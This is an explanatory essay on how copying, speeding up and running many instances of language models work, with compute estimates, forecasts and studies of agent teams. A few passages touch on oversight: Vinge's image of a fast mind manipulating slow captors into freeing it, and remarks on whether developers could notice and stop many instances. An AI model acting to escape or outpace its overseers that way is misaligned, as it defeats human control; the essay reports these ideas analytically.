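# Speed, copying and parallel instances: AI advantages without human precedent

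## What does it mean to copy an AI, speed it up and run it in parallel?

Because modern AI models, such as those that write text and computer code, are software, their developers can copy a trained model, run many copies at the same time, and often have each copy work faster than a person would. No employer can do this with human staff. AI safety researchers care about these abilities because they affect how much a group of AI systems could get done, and how much of that could happen before anyone noticed something was wrong.

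A firm that wants a thousand more specialists in contract law has to find, hire and train them, and others have already paid for each recruit's two decades of upbringing and schooling. A developer that has trained a model for the same work, and has enough spare computers, can start a thousand more copies within minutes. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives rough figures for producing a human worker: nine months of gestation, then close to two or even three decades before productive work, at an average cost in the United States of $216,000 to $252,000 over the first 18 years. Another copy of a digital mind costs only access to the hardware that runs it. Training the original model is also expensive, but the developer pays for it once, and every copy has the full benefit of that training.

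### Weights, instances, tokens and agents

To copy an AI, the developer copies a file of *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts those numbers until the model does its work well, so a copy of the file contains everything the model learned in training.

Weights on a disk do nothing. To get work out of them the developer has to load them onto a computer and run them, and one running copy, with its own conversation or task history, is an *instance*. A thousand people who consult the same chatbot at the same moment are using a thousand instances, which share their weights and differ in their histories. (They don't need a thousand separate machines. One set of weights in memory can serve many histories at once.)

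A language model reads and writes *tokens*, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. It normally writes them in order, because each new token depends on the ones before it. An *agent* is an instance that acts through tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps. It issues a command, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next command. Most worries about AI labour concern agents, since an instance that only answers questions leaves any action to the person who asked.

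### Why a hundred copies are not one fast copy

Copying an AI means reusing the result of training, which the developer pays for only once. Bostrom (2003) pointed out in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that, hardware aside, the marginal cost of one more copy of an artificial mind is close to zero. *Serial speed* is how fast one instance completes steps that must follow one another. Running an AI in parallel means running many instances at the same time. The number of instances is the *copy count*, and their total output per unit of time is the *throughput*.

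A developer with many computers may be able to copy an AI, speed it up and run it in parallel all at once, which makes the three easy to confuse. Suppose that one instance needs 100 minutes to work out a 100-step mathematical proof in which each step builds on the one before. Suppose also that it needs 100 minutes to review one contract, and that 100 unrelated contracts are waiting.

| Arrangement | One proof of 100 dependent steps | 100 separate contracts |
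|---|---|---|
| One instance | 100 minutes | 10,000 minutes (about a week) |
| 100 instances | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| One instance, ten times as fast | 10 minutes | 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) |
| 100 instances, each ten times as fast | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

Running a hundred instances doesn't speed up the proof, because each step depends on the one before it. The longest chain of steps that must happen one after another is the task's *span*. Extra copies cannot shorten it, but a faster instance can. For the contracts, throughput is the number of copies multiplied by the output of one instance, so a hundred ordinary instances beat a single one that works ten times as fast. Copying has no separate row because copying a file doesn't complete any work. It does make the second and fourth rows affordable, since the developer would otherwise have to train a hundred models.

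Real tasks don't fit neatly into either column. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching separately would find it only a bit sooner than one, and the gain would depend on how much their luck and skill varied. Sotala, drawing on the literature on parallel computing, adds that where more processors can't finish a problem sooner, they can often handle a larger version of it, or the same one in more detail. Similarly, a hundred instances that couldn't finish the proof sooner could still attempt a hundred different proofs.

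The guide argues roughly that speed is the better advantage, because a single mind with a comparable advantage in speed can do anything a collection of minds can do at least as well, without having to pass messages around. It answers the objection that a group brings varied knowledge and approaches by arguing that one fast system could try varied approaches in turn. In the example above, a single instance at a hundred times normal speed would match the hundred instances on the contracts and finish the proof in a minute.

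Cost may limit how much faster an AI can be run. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect the cost of running a digital mind faster to rise roughly in proportion to its speed at first, then more steeply near the limits of the technology. The number of copies is limited by the amount of hardware available. So a developer may well have a huge number of copies but only a modest advantage in serial speed, or the reverse, and a single figure for the amount of AI labour would not distinguish the two cases.

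### From fast minds to temporary copies

The idea is older than language models, and most of its early versions were about speed. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. While the prisoner thought for a year, the masters would do about half a minute's worth of thinking. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could, over some years, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for this kind of superiority, in which an ordinary mind runs faster.

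Vinge also thought it was the less interesting kind. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" I think the prisoner and dog examples are consistent, though they seem at first to support opposite conclusions.

at least once one asks what each mind could already do at normal speed. A human prisoner can plan an escape, given time, and speed supplies the time. A dog can't, and more time doesn't change that. The same holds for an AI model: speed multiplies whatever competence it has, and where it has none there is nothing to multiply.

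Sotala's 2012 survey went well beyond speed, sorting the possible advantages of digital minds into better hardware, the ability to improve themselves, better co-operation, and freedom from various human handicaps. It counts small advantages as well as enormous ones, since a mind only 10% faster than an otherwise equal rival gains more than an extra month over a year. Sotala lists copying under co-operation, alongside the transfer of skills, in which one mind masters something and passes it to the others as a module. Sotala notes that several of the advantages depend on digital minds being easy to understand and modify.

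The field still uses vocabulary from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. As *Superintelligence 5* summarises the chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster; a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on tasks that break into parts; and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. The guide compares these to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better ones. Serial speed and copy count correspond to the first two forms on a much smaller scale, since a thousand competent contract reviewers would be useful but would not be a superintelligence. Neither copying a model nor speeding it up directly improves the quality of its work.

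Holden Karnofsky's 2021 post *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, on his blog Cold Takes, describes how digital people might use such abilities day to day. They could copy themselves instantly, run thousands or perhaps millions of times faster, or run slower to save money. They could make hundreds of temporary copies to try different approaches to a problem, then keep the most successful one and copy it many times. Teams could speed up or slow down so that each part of a project was ready just when the next team needed it, an idea Karnofsky took from *Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about a world of simulated brains.

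### What carries over to language models

Much of this literature focuses on the *upload* or *brain emulation*, a human brain scanned and run as a computer program. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* takes simulated human brains as its central case, and assumes that they are conscious and have human rights. Bostrom's book uses an emulation on fast hardware as its simplest example of a speed superintelligence, though its argument also covers artificial intelligence. Sotala treats uploads and artificial general intelligence together, and Vinge describes a fast human-equivalent mind without specifying what kind it is. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* states that nobody can build an upload today, and defends the thought experiment partly as a way to form intuitions about how productive advanced AI could be.

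Language models can be copied in almost the same way as uploads. If anything, copying them is simpler, since the weights are already a file and nobody needs to scan a brain. An upload would remember its life up to the scan, including last week's work, whereas a new instance of a language model has what training put into the weights and nothing of what other instances have done since. To duplicate an instance halfway through a job, a developer also has to copy its task history, which is data too.

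Temporary copies are already routine with language models. A developer starts an instance for a task and ends it when the task is done. Karnofsky assumed that his temporary copies were people, so he gave them a pleasant virtual retirement at a slow, cheap speed. Whether language models are owed anything similar depends on whether they have experiences or interests that matter morally. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds do have moral status, current software practices would create enormous numbers of very short lives. Making many attempts and keeping the best one also works for language models, provided that somebody can tell which attempt is best.

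Speed is easier to define for a brain emulation than for a language model. An emulation can be compared with the brain it imitates, so "a thousand times faster" means a thousand years of thinking in one. How a language model's speed compares with a person's depends on the task, how fast the model produces tokens, how many it uses, and how long it waits for tools. An agent that needs the result of a two-hour test has to wait two hours, as a person would.

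Comparisons between hardware and neuron speeds are a poor guide to how fast language models work. The reading guide reports Bostrom's estimate that computer components run about ten million times faster than neurons. Shulman and Bostrom argue from a similar gap that, with enough hardware, minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans. But a model performs a vast number of elementary operations to produce a single token, so component speed sets only a rough upper limit, and the model's actual speed has to be measured.

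Shared learning carries over only in part. In the usual arrangement the weights stay fixed while an instance runs, so what one instance learns does not automatically reach the others. It can leave them notes, or the developer can train the model further on the record of its work and distribute the new weights. The second method comes close to Sotala's transfer of skills, but it requires another round of training, and the skill is not a separate module that can be copied across. Perfect co-operation is even less certain. Identical weights give instances the same starting dispositions, but different histories and instructions may be enough to make them behave differently.

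### What has a human precedent and what does not

Working in parallel is the most familiar of the three, since firms, armies and universities all put thousands of people to work at once and have long experience of which tasks divide well. Sotala mentions Bach's 2010 argument that such organisations are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so artificial general intelligence would give them more power without changing the kind of power they have.

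This is partly right, but as Sotala observes, an organisation can gain parallel capacity by adding people, not serial speed. It also tends to lose efficiency as it grows, and it is often slower than its own members. In the reading guide's example, a shop employee can react to a thief on the spot, while the company may have taken months or years to work out the procedures and incentives that put the employee there. Bostrom similarly denied in 2003 that the scientific community counts as an intellect, since nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it. AI instances don't face the same limit, because a group of them can be large and each member can also be fast.

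Serial speed has partial precedents in machines. Calculators have done arithmetic faster than people for decades, and automated trading systems act faster than any trader can follow. But those machines do narrow work that their designers specified in advance, whereas an agent can be fast at work that used to need a person's judgement.

Copying a trained mind has no human precedent. Textbooks and apprenticeships come closest, but they pass on skill slowly and incompletely, and each learner has to learn it again. People have long copied software, but software that can do a broad range of skilled work is new. An employer with one good AI worker can therefore have as many copies as the hardware allows.

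Employers have also never been able to pause human workers, store them without pay and restart them in an identical state, or return them to how they were before a bad week. Sotala, following earlier work by Carl Shulman, describes saving a copy of an upload while it is rested and motivated, then deleting the running copy when it tires and starting again from the saved one. Every new instance of a language model already starts from the same weights. A developer can also replace the entire workforce with a newer model at once. Shulman and Bostrom contrast this with the nine months it takes to produce a human baby.

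People can take some reassurance from how quickly AI instances can be stopped. A developer can shut down a thousand instances far more quickly than a company could dismiss a thousand employees, but only if the developer knows the instances are running, understands that they should stop, and controls the computers they run on.

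## How many copies can be run, and how fast?

Training a large model takes so much computing power that, once it ends, the developer could use the same hardware to run tens of thousands of copies at once, and perhaps far more.

### From the training bill to the copy count

To produce one token, a model uses each of its *parameters* (the individual numbers in its weights) about once, in one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token. Training takes about 6N operations per token. The computer first runs the model forwards, which takes about 2N operations, and then works backwards through it to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about 4N.

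Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6 × N × D operations, and generating one token takes 2 × N. The operations used for training could therefore generate 3 × D tokens, or three for every token in the training text. N cancels out, so the ratio is the same for small and large models. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, fits the rule well. Its training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and generating each token takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹, so the same number of operations as its training could generate roughly 900 billion tokens, three times the 300 billion or so it was trained on.

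The number of copies depends on how long training took and how fast each instance runs. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. Over the next 90 days, the same hardware could generate 45 trillion tokens, or 500 billion a day. An instance that writes 50 tokens a second continuously produces 4.3 million a day, so the developer could run about 116,000 instances at once.

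Chips work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train a model, and this calculation doesn't account for the difference. Erdil (2025) estimates in *Inference economics of language models* that chips do three to five times less useful arithmetic when a model generates text than when it processes a prompt. Training resembles processing a prompt, because the text already exists and the chips can handle many tokens at once. If the drop from training to generation is similar, the three tokens fall to one or slightly less, and the 116,000 instances fall to between 23,000 and 39,000.

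### Where the three-to-one rule goes wrong

The rule suits a model that learned mostly by reading text, but developers now also rely heavily on *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to good results. The model has to generate those attempts before it can learn from them, and many are useless. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, guesses that in 2024 OpenAI generated about 16 tokens with one of its models for each token good enough to train on. Dean was describing synthetic training data, but the same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning. Generating 16 tokens at 2N each and training on the one kept at 6N takes 38N, enough compute to generate 19 tokens instead of three. The rule may therefore badly understate how many copies of a recent model its training compute could run.

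Long contexts have the opposite effect. To produce each new token, an instance needs stored data about everything already in its conversation or task history, so a longer history means more data for the chips to fetch. Erdil calculates the effect for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. At 100,000 tokens of context, each new token requires fetching 36 gigabytes of stored history, while the weights take up 244 gigabytes. With more than about seven instances running together, the chips fetch more data for the histories than for the weights. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, fetching the histories alone costs about $6 per million tokens. Other designs store much less data, with DeepSeek-V3 storing about a sixth as much per token. Agents tend to build up long histories as they work, so the cost of long contexts matters more for them than for a chatbot that answers one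 question.

Many large models are also *sparse*, meaning that each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, N counts only the active parameters, and the three-to-one ratio still holds because sparsity reduces the compute for training and running alike. But different tokens use different parts of the model. If each token uses an eighth of the specialised parts, a single instance needs to read only that eighth from memory for each token, while 32 instances running together need nearly all of them. Sparse models have a low cost per token mainly when an operator runs many instances at once.

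### Trading copies for speed

Operators normally run many instances of a model together, whether or not the model is sparse. To generate a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from its memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic. For a model with 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, one Nvidia H100 chip needs, under ideal conditions, about 4.8 milliseconds to fetch the weights and 0.016 milliseconds to do one token's arithmetic. Operators therefore group requests into a *batch* and use each fetch for all of them.

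Erdil's formula implies that about 300 instances can share each fetch of the model's weights before the arithmetic takes longer than the fetch. Up to that point, each instance writes about 200 tokens a second regardless of how many share the chip, so the chip's total output rises from 200 tokens a second with one instance to about 60,000 with 300. Beyond that, each added instance slows the others.

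In this simple case, running instances faster hardly reduces the number that can run. The tradeoff is much greater for large models, which need many chips working together. The chips exchange intermediate results several times in each layer, and the exchanges take longer when the batch is bigger. To make instances faster, an operator spreads the model over more chips and puts fewer instances in each batch, and both choices waste capacity.

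*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* cites a measurement of the effect.

In that measurement, which the 2026 paper takes from Zhuang and colleagues, increasing simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6. If cost is proportional to machine time, six times as many instances produced only 2.6 times as many tokens in the same time, and each instance ran at a little under half its earlier speed.

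Erdil calculates the trade-off for several well-known models on H100s. The economical setting below is the one Erdil expects a commercial provider to choose, given what customers will pay for speed. The fastest setting serves one instance at a time, regardless of cost.

| Model | Economical: tokens per second, each instance | Instances in the batch | Chips | Fastest: tokens per second, one instance | Chips |
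|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | 136 | 7 | 189 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | 58 | 8 | 122 | 48 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | 213 | 100 | 106 | 460 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | 247 | 54 | 215 | 14 |

With Llama 3 70B, each chip produces about 2,080 tokens a second at the economical setting and about 8 at the fastest. Choosing the fastest setting would make one instance 77% faster but cut total output by more than 99%. That would not be a sensible choice, and there are settings in between, but the table shows roughly how little extra speed even unlimited spending buys on this hardware.

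Delays in communication between chips limit how fast an instance can run, and past a certain point, adding chips makes the model slower. Without these delays, according to Erdil, an operator could quadruple an instance's speed for each doubling of the cost per token, indefinitely.

Operators can gain speed without giving up copies. In *speculative decoding*, which the table already assumes, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Erdil finds this can roughly double speed at the same cost per token. Specialised chips also help. In Erdil's data, Groq, a company that builds its own chips for running models, was two to three times as fast as the fastest Nvidia-based services.

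### Tokens per second and human hours

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses a figure of roughly 380 words a minute for human thought in its comparisons. That is about 500 tokens a minute, or 8 a second. The economical speeds in the table are 7 to 14 times as high.

A model may need far more tokens than a person for the same job, though. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems handle long tasks, has a set of software tasks with known human completion times. On the tasks that take a person an hour, Epoch estimates that GPT-5 usually uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens, while a person thinking at 380 words a minute uses about 30,000 in that hour. At 100 tokens a second, which is 12 times as fast as a person thinks, GPT-5 would need between 17 minutes and nearly 3 hours of writing time for the same task.

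Reasoning can also delay the start of each answer. The newsletter issue *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* lists a wait of 108 seconds before the first token from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that always reasons before it answers. With that delay at each of 100 steps, an agent would wait three hours in total. The delay presumably varies a lot, since users can choose among five levels of reasoning effort.

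METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It doesn't measure the model's speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes METR as finding that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, which could be misread as the model's own working time. The model had about even odds of completing tasks that would take a skilled person that long, and it might have spent one hour on them or thirty.

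Anthropic has drawn the same distinction for an earlier model. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, yet only about one turn in a thousand in Claude Code, its coding tool, lasted longer than 42 minutes. These short turns don't prove the model was fast, because Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt it. A longer time horizon means that a model can take on bigger jobs, but someone has to time the model to know how soon it would finish them.

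### Seven million digital workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI tried to estimate how many people it would take to match the output of OpenAI's hardware on the tasks that AI systems can already do.

Epoch first estimated tokens per day in two ways, from computing capacity and from usage. OpenAI appeared to have the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for serving models, enough for around 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. For the usage estimate, ChatGPT was handling perhaps 4 billion messages a day. Epoch assumed 4,000 tokens per message and added a quarter for software that uses the models directly, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two estimates gave a median of about 19 trillion. For comparison, Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025.

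A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives 80 million workers, if a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. But on METR's tasks, GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch combined the approaches into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

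The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom, so the 7 million should be read only as a rough order of magnitude. Most of the uncertainty comes from converting model tokens into human work. Epoch points out that the conversion rate varies by task, and that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would take. An older method divides the available computing power by an estimate of the brain's, and yields only about 100,000 workers. I trust it less, because nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, and a language model doesn't have to imitate a brain to do a job.

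Epoch restricts the claim to tasks that the models can do. Seven million digital workers could not take over the jobs of 7 million employees, because most jobs include work that current models fail at however many tokens they use. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute tested six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Even on tasks that models can do, not all of the tokens they generate turn into finished results.

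The number of digital workers also differs from the number of instances. At 100 tokens a second around the clock, about 2.2 million instances would produce 19 trillion tokens a day. Whether they amount to 2 million workers or 80 million depends on how many tokens are taken to equal one worker's daily output. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, faces a related problem when counting AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, because one model on one group of chips might serve as a virtual friend to a hundred people. Shiller counts all hundred friends, since each is a separate individual from its user's point of view. For estimating labour, the number of tokens and what each one achieves are safer guides than a head count.

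### What the 2026 figures change

Epoch AI has since revised its hardware estimates. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 (90% interval: 1.25 to 2.19 million), up from 386,000 a year earlier. OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving models, so roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents were available for serving by the end of the year. That is 1.8 times the 480,000 assumed in the digital-worker estimate, and would raise that estimate from 7 million to about 13 million if nothing else had changed.

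The number has probably grown a lot since then. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You cites outside forecasts of another year of roughly fourfold growth for both OpenAI and Anthropic. With the same split, OpenAI would end 2026 with the equivalent of about 50 million digital workers. This estimate updates only one input. Newer models may need more operations per token, agents with long histories certainly cost more to run than short chats, and the number of tokens per task may have risen or fallen.

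New hardware increases the number of copies a developer can run much more than it increases their speed. Across three generations of Nvidia chips, Erdil found that speed at a fixed cost per token rose by only about 25% per generation. A developer whose computing power quadruples in a year can run about four times as many instances of the same model, each only slightly faster than before. By Erdil's rule of thumb, a conventional model with four times as many parameters runs at half the speed.

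All these figures describe what the hardware could support. The best public figure for how many agents a developer actually runs comes from Anthropic. In September 2026 it reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time during August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as "over 30,000". The count excludes agents on Anthropic's other internal platforms and those run by its customers.

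Hardware probably doesn't limit the number to 30,000. If all of those agents wrote 100 tokens a second around the clock, they would produce about 260 billion tokens a day. At the ratio of tokens to chips in Epoch's estimate for OpenAI, that would take about 6,500 H100-equivalents, or around half a percent of the 1.19 million that Epoch estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Bigger models and longer contexts could raise the number of chips needed tenfold, but that would still be only about 5% of the total. Shiller expects that demand will limit the number of digital minds in general more often than the supply of chips will.

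Mint reports from the same disclosure that Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If those 30,000 agents made all of them and ran around the clock, each made a decision about every 80 seconds on average, including time spent waiting for tests and other tools. That pace wouldn't be unusual for human office workers, though having 30,000 of them work through the night would be.

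### Two forecasts against the record

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt forecast that a large language model in 2030 would run at 5 times human thinking speed, with a range from 0.5 to 20 times. He also expected its training budget to be enough for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million years. Both ranges run from his 25th to his 75th percentile. At 5 times human speed, 1.8 million copies would finish this work in 2.4 months.

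Steinhardt reached the second figure by scaling up from GPT-3. The computing used to train GPT-3 could have run it for about 3,400 years of human-speed thinking. He projected that training runs in 2030 would use about 33,000 times as much computing. Under the standard scaling rules, developers split extra computing evenly between a larger model and more text, so the years of thinking grow with the square root of the training computing, or about 180-fold. GPT-3 was also about four times too large for the computing used to train it, and correcting for that raises the total fourfold, to about 2.5 million years. Steinhardt then lowered this estimate to allow for a shortage of training text.

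Measured in raw tokens, Steinhardt's forecast came true years early. At 500 tokens a minute around the clock, 1.8 million years of thinking is about 470 trillion tokens. OpenAI was producing that many every 25 days in late 2025, based on Epoch's estimate of 19 trillion a day. The comparison makes present output look somewhat better against the forecast than it should, because Steinhardt counted only the hardware needed for training and noted that a developer could run more copies by buying more. It also assumes that each token is equal to a token of human thought. At the rates on METR's tasks, 470 trillion tokens would amount to between 54,000 and 540,000 years of round-the-clock human work.

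The speed forecast has held up as well, at least in tokens per second. Five times human speed is about 42 tokens a second, and every economical setting in Erdil's table exceeds it. But Steinhardt also thought that a developer could reach 125 times human speed, or more than 1,000 tokens a second, by paying five times as much per operation. He relied on the principle that speed can quadruple each time cost doubles, and Erdil wrote partly to explain why this fails in practice. The fastest large model in Erdil's table reaches 215 tokens a second on H100s. Specialised chips may close some of the gap, but I wouldn't count on 125 times human speed for a large model without seeing it measured.

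*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, projected higher speeds. In its supplement on computing, Dean expects a leading AI company to be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of the company's computing power. The supplement's table for the last quarter of 2027 lists fewer copies, 600,000, each running at 430 tokens a second, which is about 50 times the human rate of 8 tokens a second.

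Dean calculates the tradeoff between the number of instances and their speed for a model with 10 trillion parameters on 1,000 units of a hypothetical 2027 chip. With one copy of the weights on each chip and as many instances as memory allows, the chips could run 440,000 instances at 45 tokens a second each. With each copy of the weights spread over ten chips and serving only ten instances, they could run 1,000 instances at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each instance would be 30 times as fast, but total output would fall by a factor of about 15.

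So far the hardware forecast looks accurate. Dean projected that the leading company would use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents during 2025 and 4 million during 2026. Epoch's figures for OpenAI are close to that path, rising from 386,000 to 1.74 million over 2025 and possibly reaching about 7 million by the end of 2026. Agent numbers are further from the forecast. Dean projected 300,000 copies automating research in the first quarter of 2027, ten times what Anthropic reported on its busiest platform in August 2026. A company with spare chips could make up that difference quickly if it had useful work for the extra agents.

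The speed is harder to believe. It depends on a chip designed for running models, with about 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. It also depends on the best model shrinking from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while becoming far more capable. Dean's fastest case also assumes that the ten chips can exchange data without delay, but in Erdil's analysis that delay is the main reason large models are slow.

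## How much useful work do many fast copies do?

Suppose a software project would take one agent 30,000 hours, and Anthropic gave it to all 30,000 agents on its busiest internal platform. The job would almost certainly take them more than an hour. Many would sit idle until others had finished the pieces they needed, and some would repeat work another agent had already done. How much useful work an *instance-hour* (one instance running for one hour) produces depends on how well the job divides and on what the instances have to wait for.

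### What extra copies cannot shorten

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that has to run step by step limits how much extra processors can speed up the whole. His argument, now known as Amdahl's law, also applies to copies of an AI. Suppose a job takes one copy 100 hours, and 10 of those hours are work that can't be divided. Ten copies can split the other 90 hours and finish in 10 + 9 = 19 hours. A hundred copies need 10.9 hours. No number of copies can finish in less than 10 hours, so the speedup never exceeds tenfold.

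If a fraction *s* of a job can't be split among copies, *n* copies finish the job 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*) times as fast as one copy would.

| Copies | Speedup if 10% is indivisible | Speedup if 1% is indivisible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 |
| 30,000 | 10.0 | 99.7 |

When 10% of a job can't be split between copies, going from 100 copies to 30,000 speeds it up by only about 9%. Reorganising the job so that only 1% can't be split would let the 30,000 copies finish it about ten times as fast.

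This matters less to a developer with many jobs to run. The same 30,000 agents could form 3,000 teams of ten, each finishing its own job about five times as fast as one agent would.

Real projects rarely consist of one indivisible block and one divisible block. Most have many chains of steps that run side by side and meet at various points. Computer scientists describe such a project by its *work*, the time one copy would need to do everything, and its span. The project can't finish sooner than either limit allows:

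finishing time ≥ the larger of (span) and (work ÷ number of copies)

Suppose a project has 1,000 hours of work and a span of 40 hours, meaning that its longest chain of dependent steps takes 40 hours. Ten copies need at least 100 hours to finish it. Twenty-five copies need at least 40 hours, and even 25,000 copies can't lower that minimum. Scheduling theory also gives an upper limit. If no copy sits idle while a step is ready for it, the project takes at most the span plus the work divided by the number of copies, so 25 copies would finish within 80 hours and 1,000 copies within 41. Both limits optimistically assume that copies hand work to one another instantly and never duplicate it.

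### Where serial speed helps

A faster model shortens only the part of the span when it is working. Suppose the model spends 30 hours of the 40-hour span above reading, reasoning and writing, and 10 hours waiting for things outside it. A model ten times as fast would cut the span to 13 hours, and one a hundred times as fast would cut it to 10.3. The waiting limits the gain from speed, just as the indivisible part limited the gain from copies.

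Some waits depend on physics or logistics, such as an experiment that takes a day or a part that comes by ship. Others depend on people. If a manager answers messages in the morning, even a fast agent has to wait until then for a reply.

Copies can overlap these waits when the waits don't depend on one another. A hundred agents could start a hundred one-day experiments today and have all the results tomorrow, if the laboratory has room. But if the design of each experiment depends on the result of the last, twenty experiments take twenty days, no matter how many agents there are or how fast they think.

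### Repeated attempts and the cost of talking

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem and keep the best answer. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Ten attempts give a 65% chance, 22 give 90%, and 44 give 99%. The second 22 attempts take as much compute as the first 22 but add only 9 percentage points.

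Copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems, so adding copies probably helps less than it would if their failures were independent. A model with a 10% success rate could be one that always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine, in which case repeating its attempts achieves nothing. Picking out the best answer is easy if a computer can check it, as with a formal proof, and much harder with a business plan.

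Dividing a problem avoids the duplication but requires coordination. If every member of a team has to keep in touch with every other, a team of *n* has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to maintain, which is 28 for eight agents and 2,016 for 64. Software managers know this problem from Fred Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, which argued that adding people to a late project makes it later.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in teams of agents that built applications. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose as the agents needed more coordination. A larger team might still finish sooner, but it would use more tokens per agent.

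### Single agents against teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough controlled comparison of single agents and teams so far. It tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave a single agent and each team the same tools, instructions and total budget.

The teams came in four kinds. In an independent team, agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator agent assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, agents debated with one another. A hybrid team had both an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents. The team percentages below are changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

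| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all six task sets and all kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%, but results differed greatly between tasks that can be divided and tasks that can't. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent had to do these one at a time and ran out of budget before it had looked widely enough.

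The Minecraft tasks required a few steps in order. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although every agent had access to both the recipe and the inventory. Their messages to each other used up the budget that the crafting agent needed for reasoning.

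Teams also helped less when a single agent already did well. Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to make results worse. This was the study's most robust statistical result, and it suggests that better models will gain less from teamwork on any given task. But better models also make harder tasks possible, and single agents would start with low success rates on those.

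Coordination grew quickly with team size. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which turns increase with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, and extrapolated from it to predict 157 turns for a team of ten.

These experiments leave open whether large AI workforces work, because they tested only whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of computing among several agents. A developer with thousands of idle chips would give each new agent its own computing budget. Kim and colleagues measured success rates, and a team that succeeds no more often than one agent may still finish a long job sooner.

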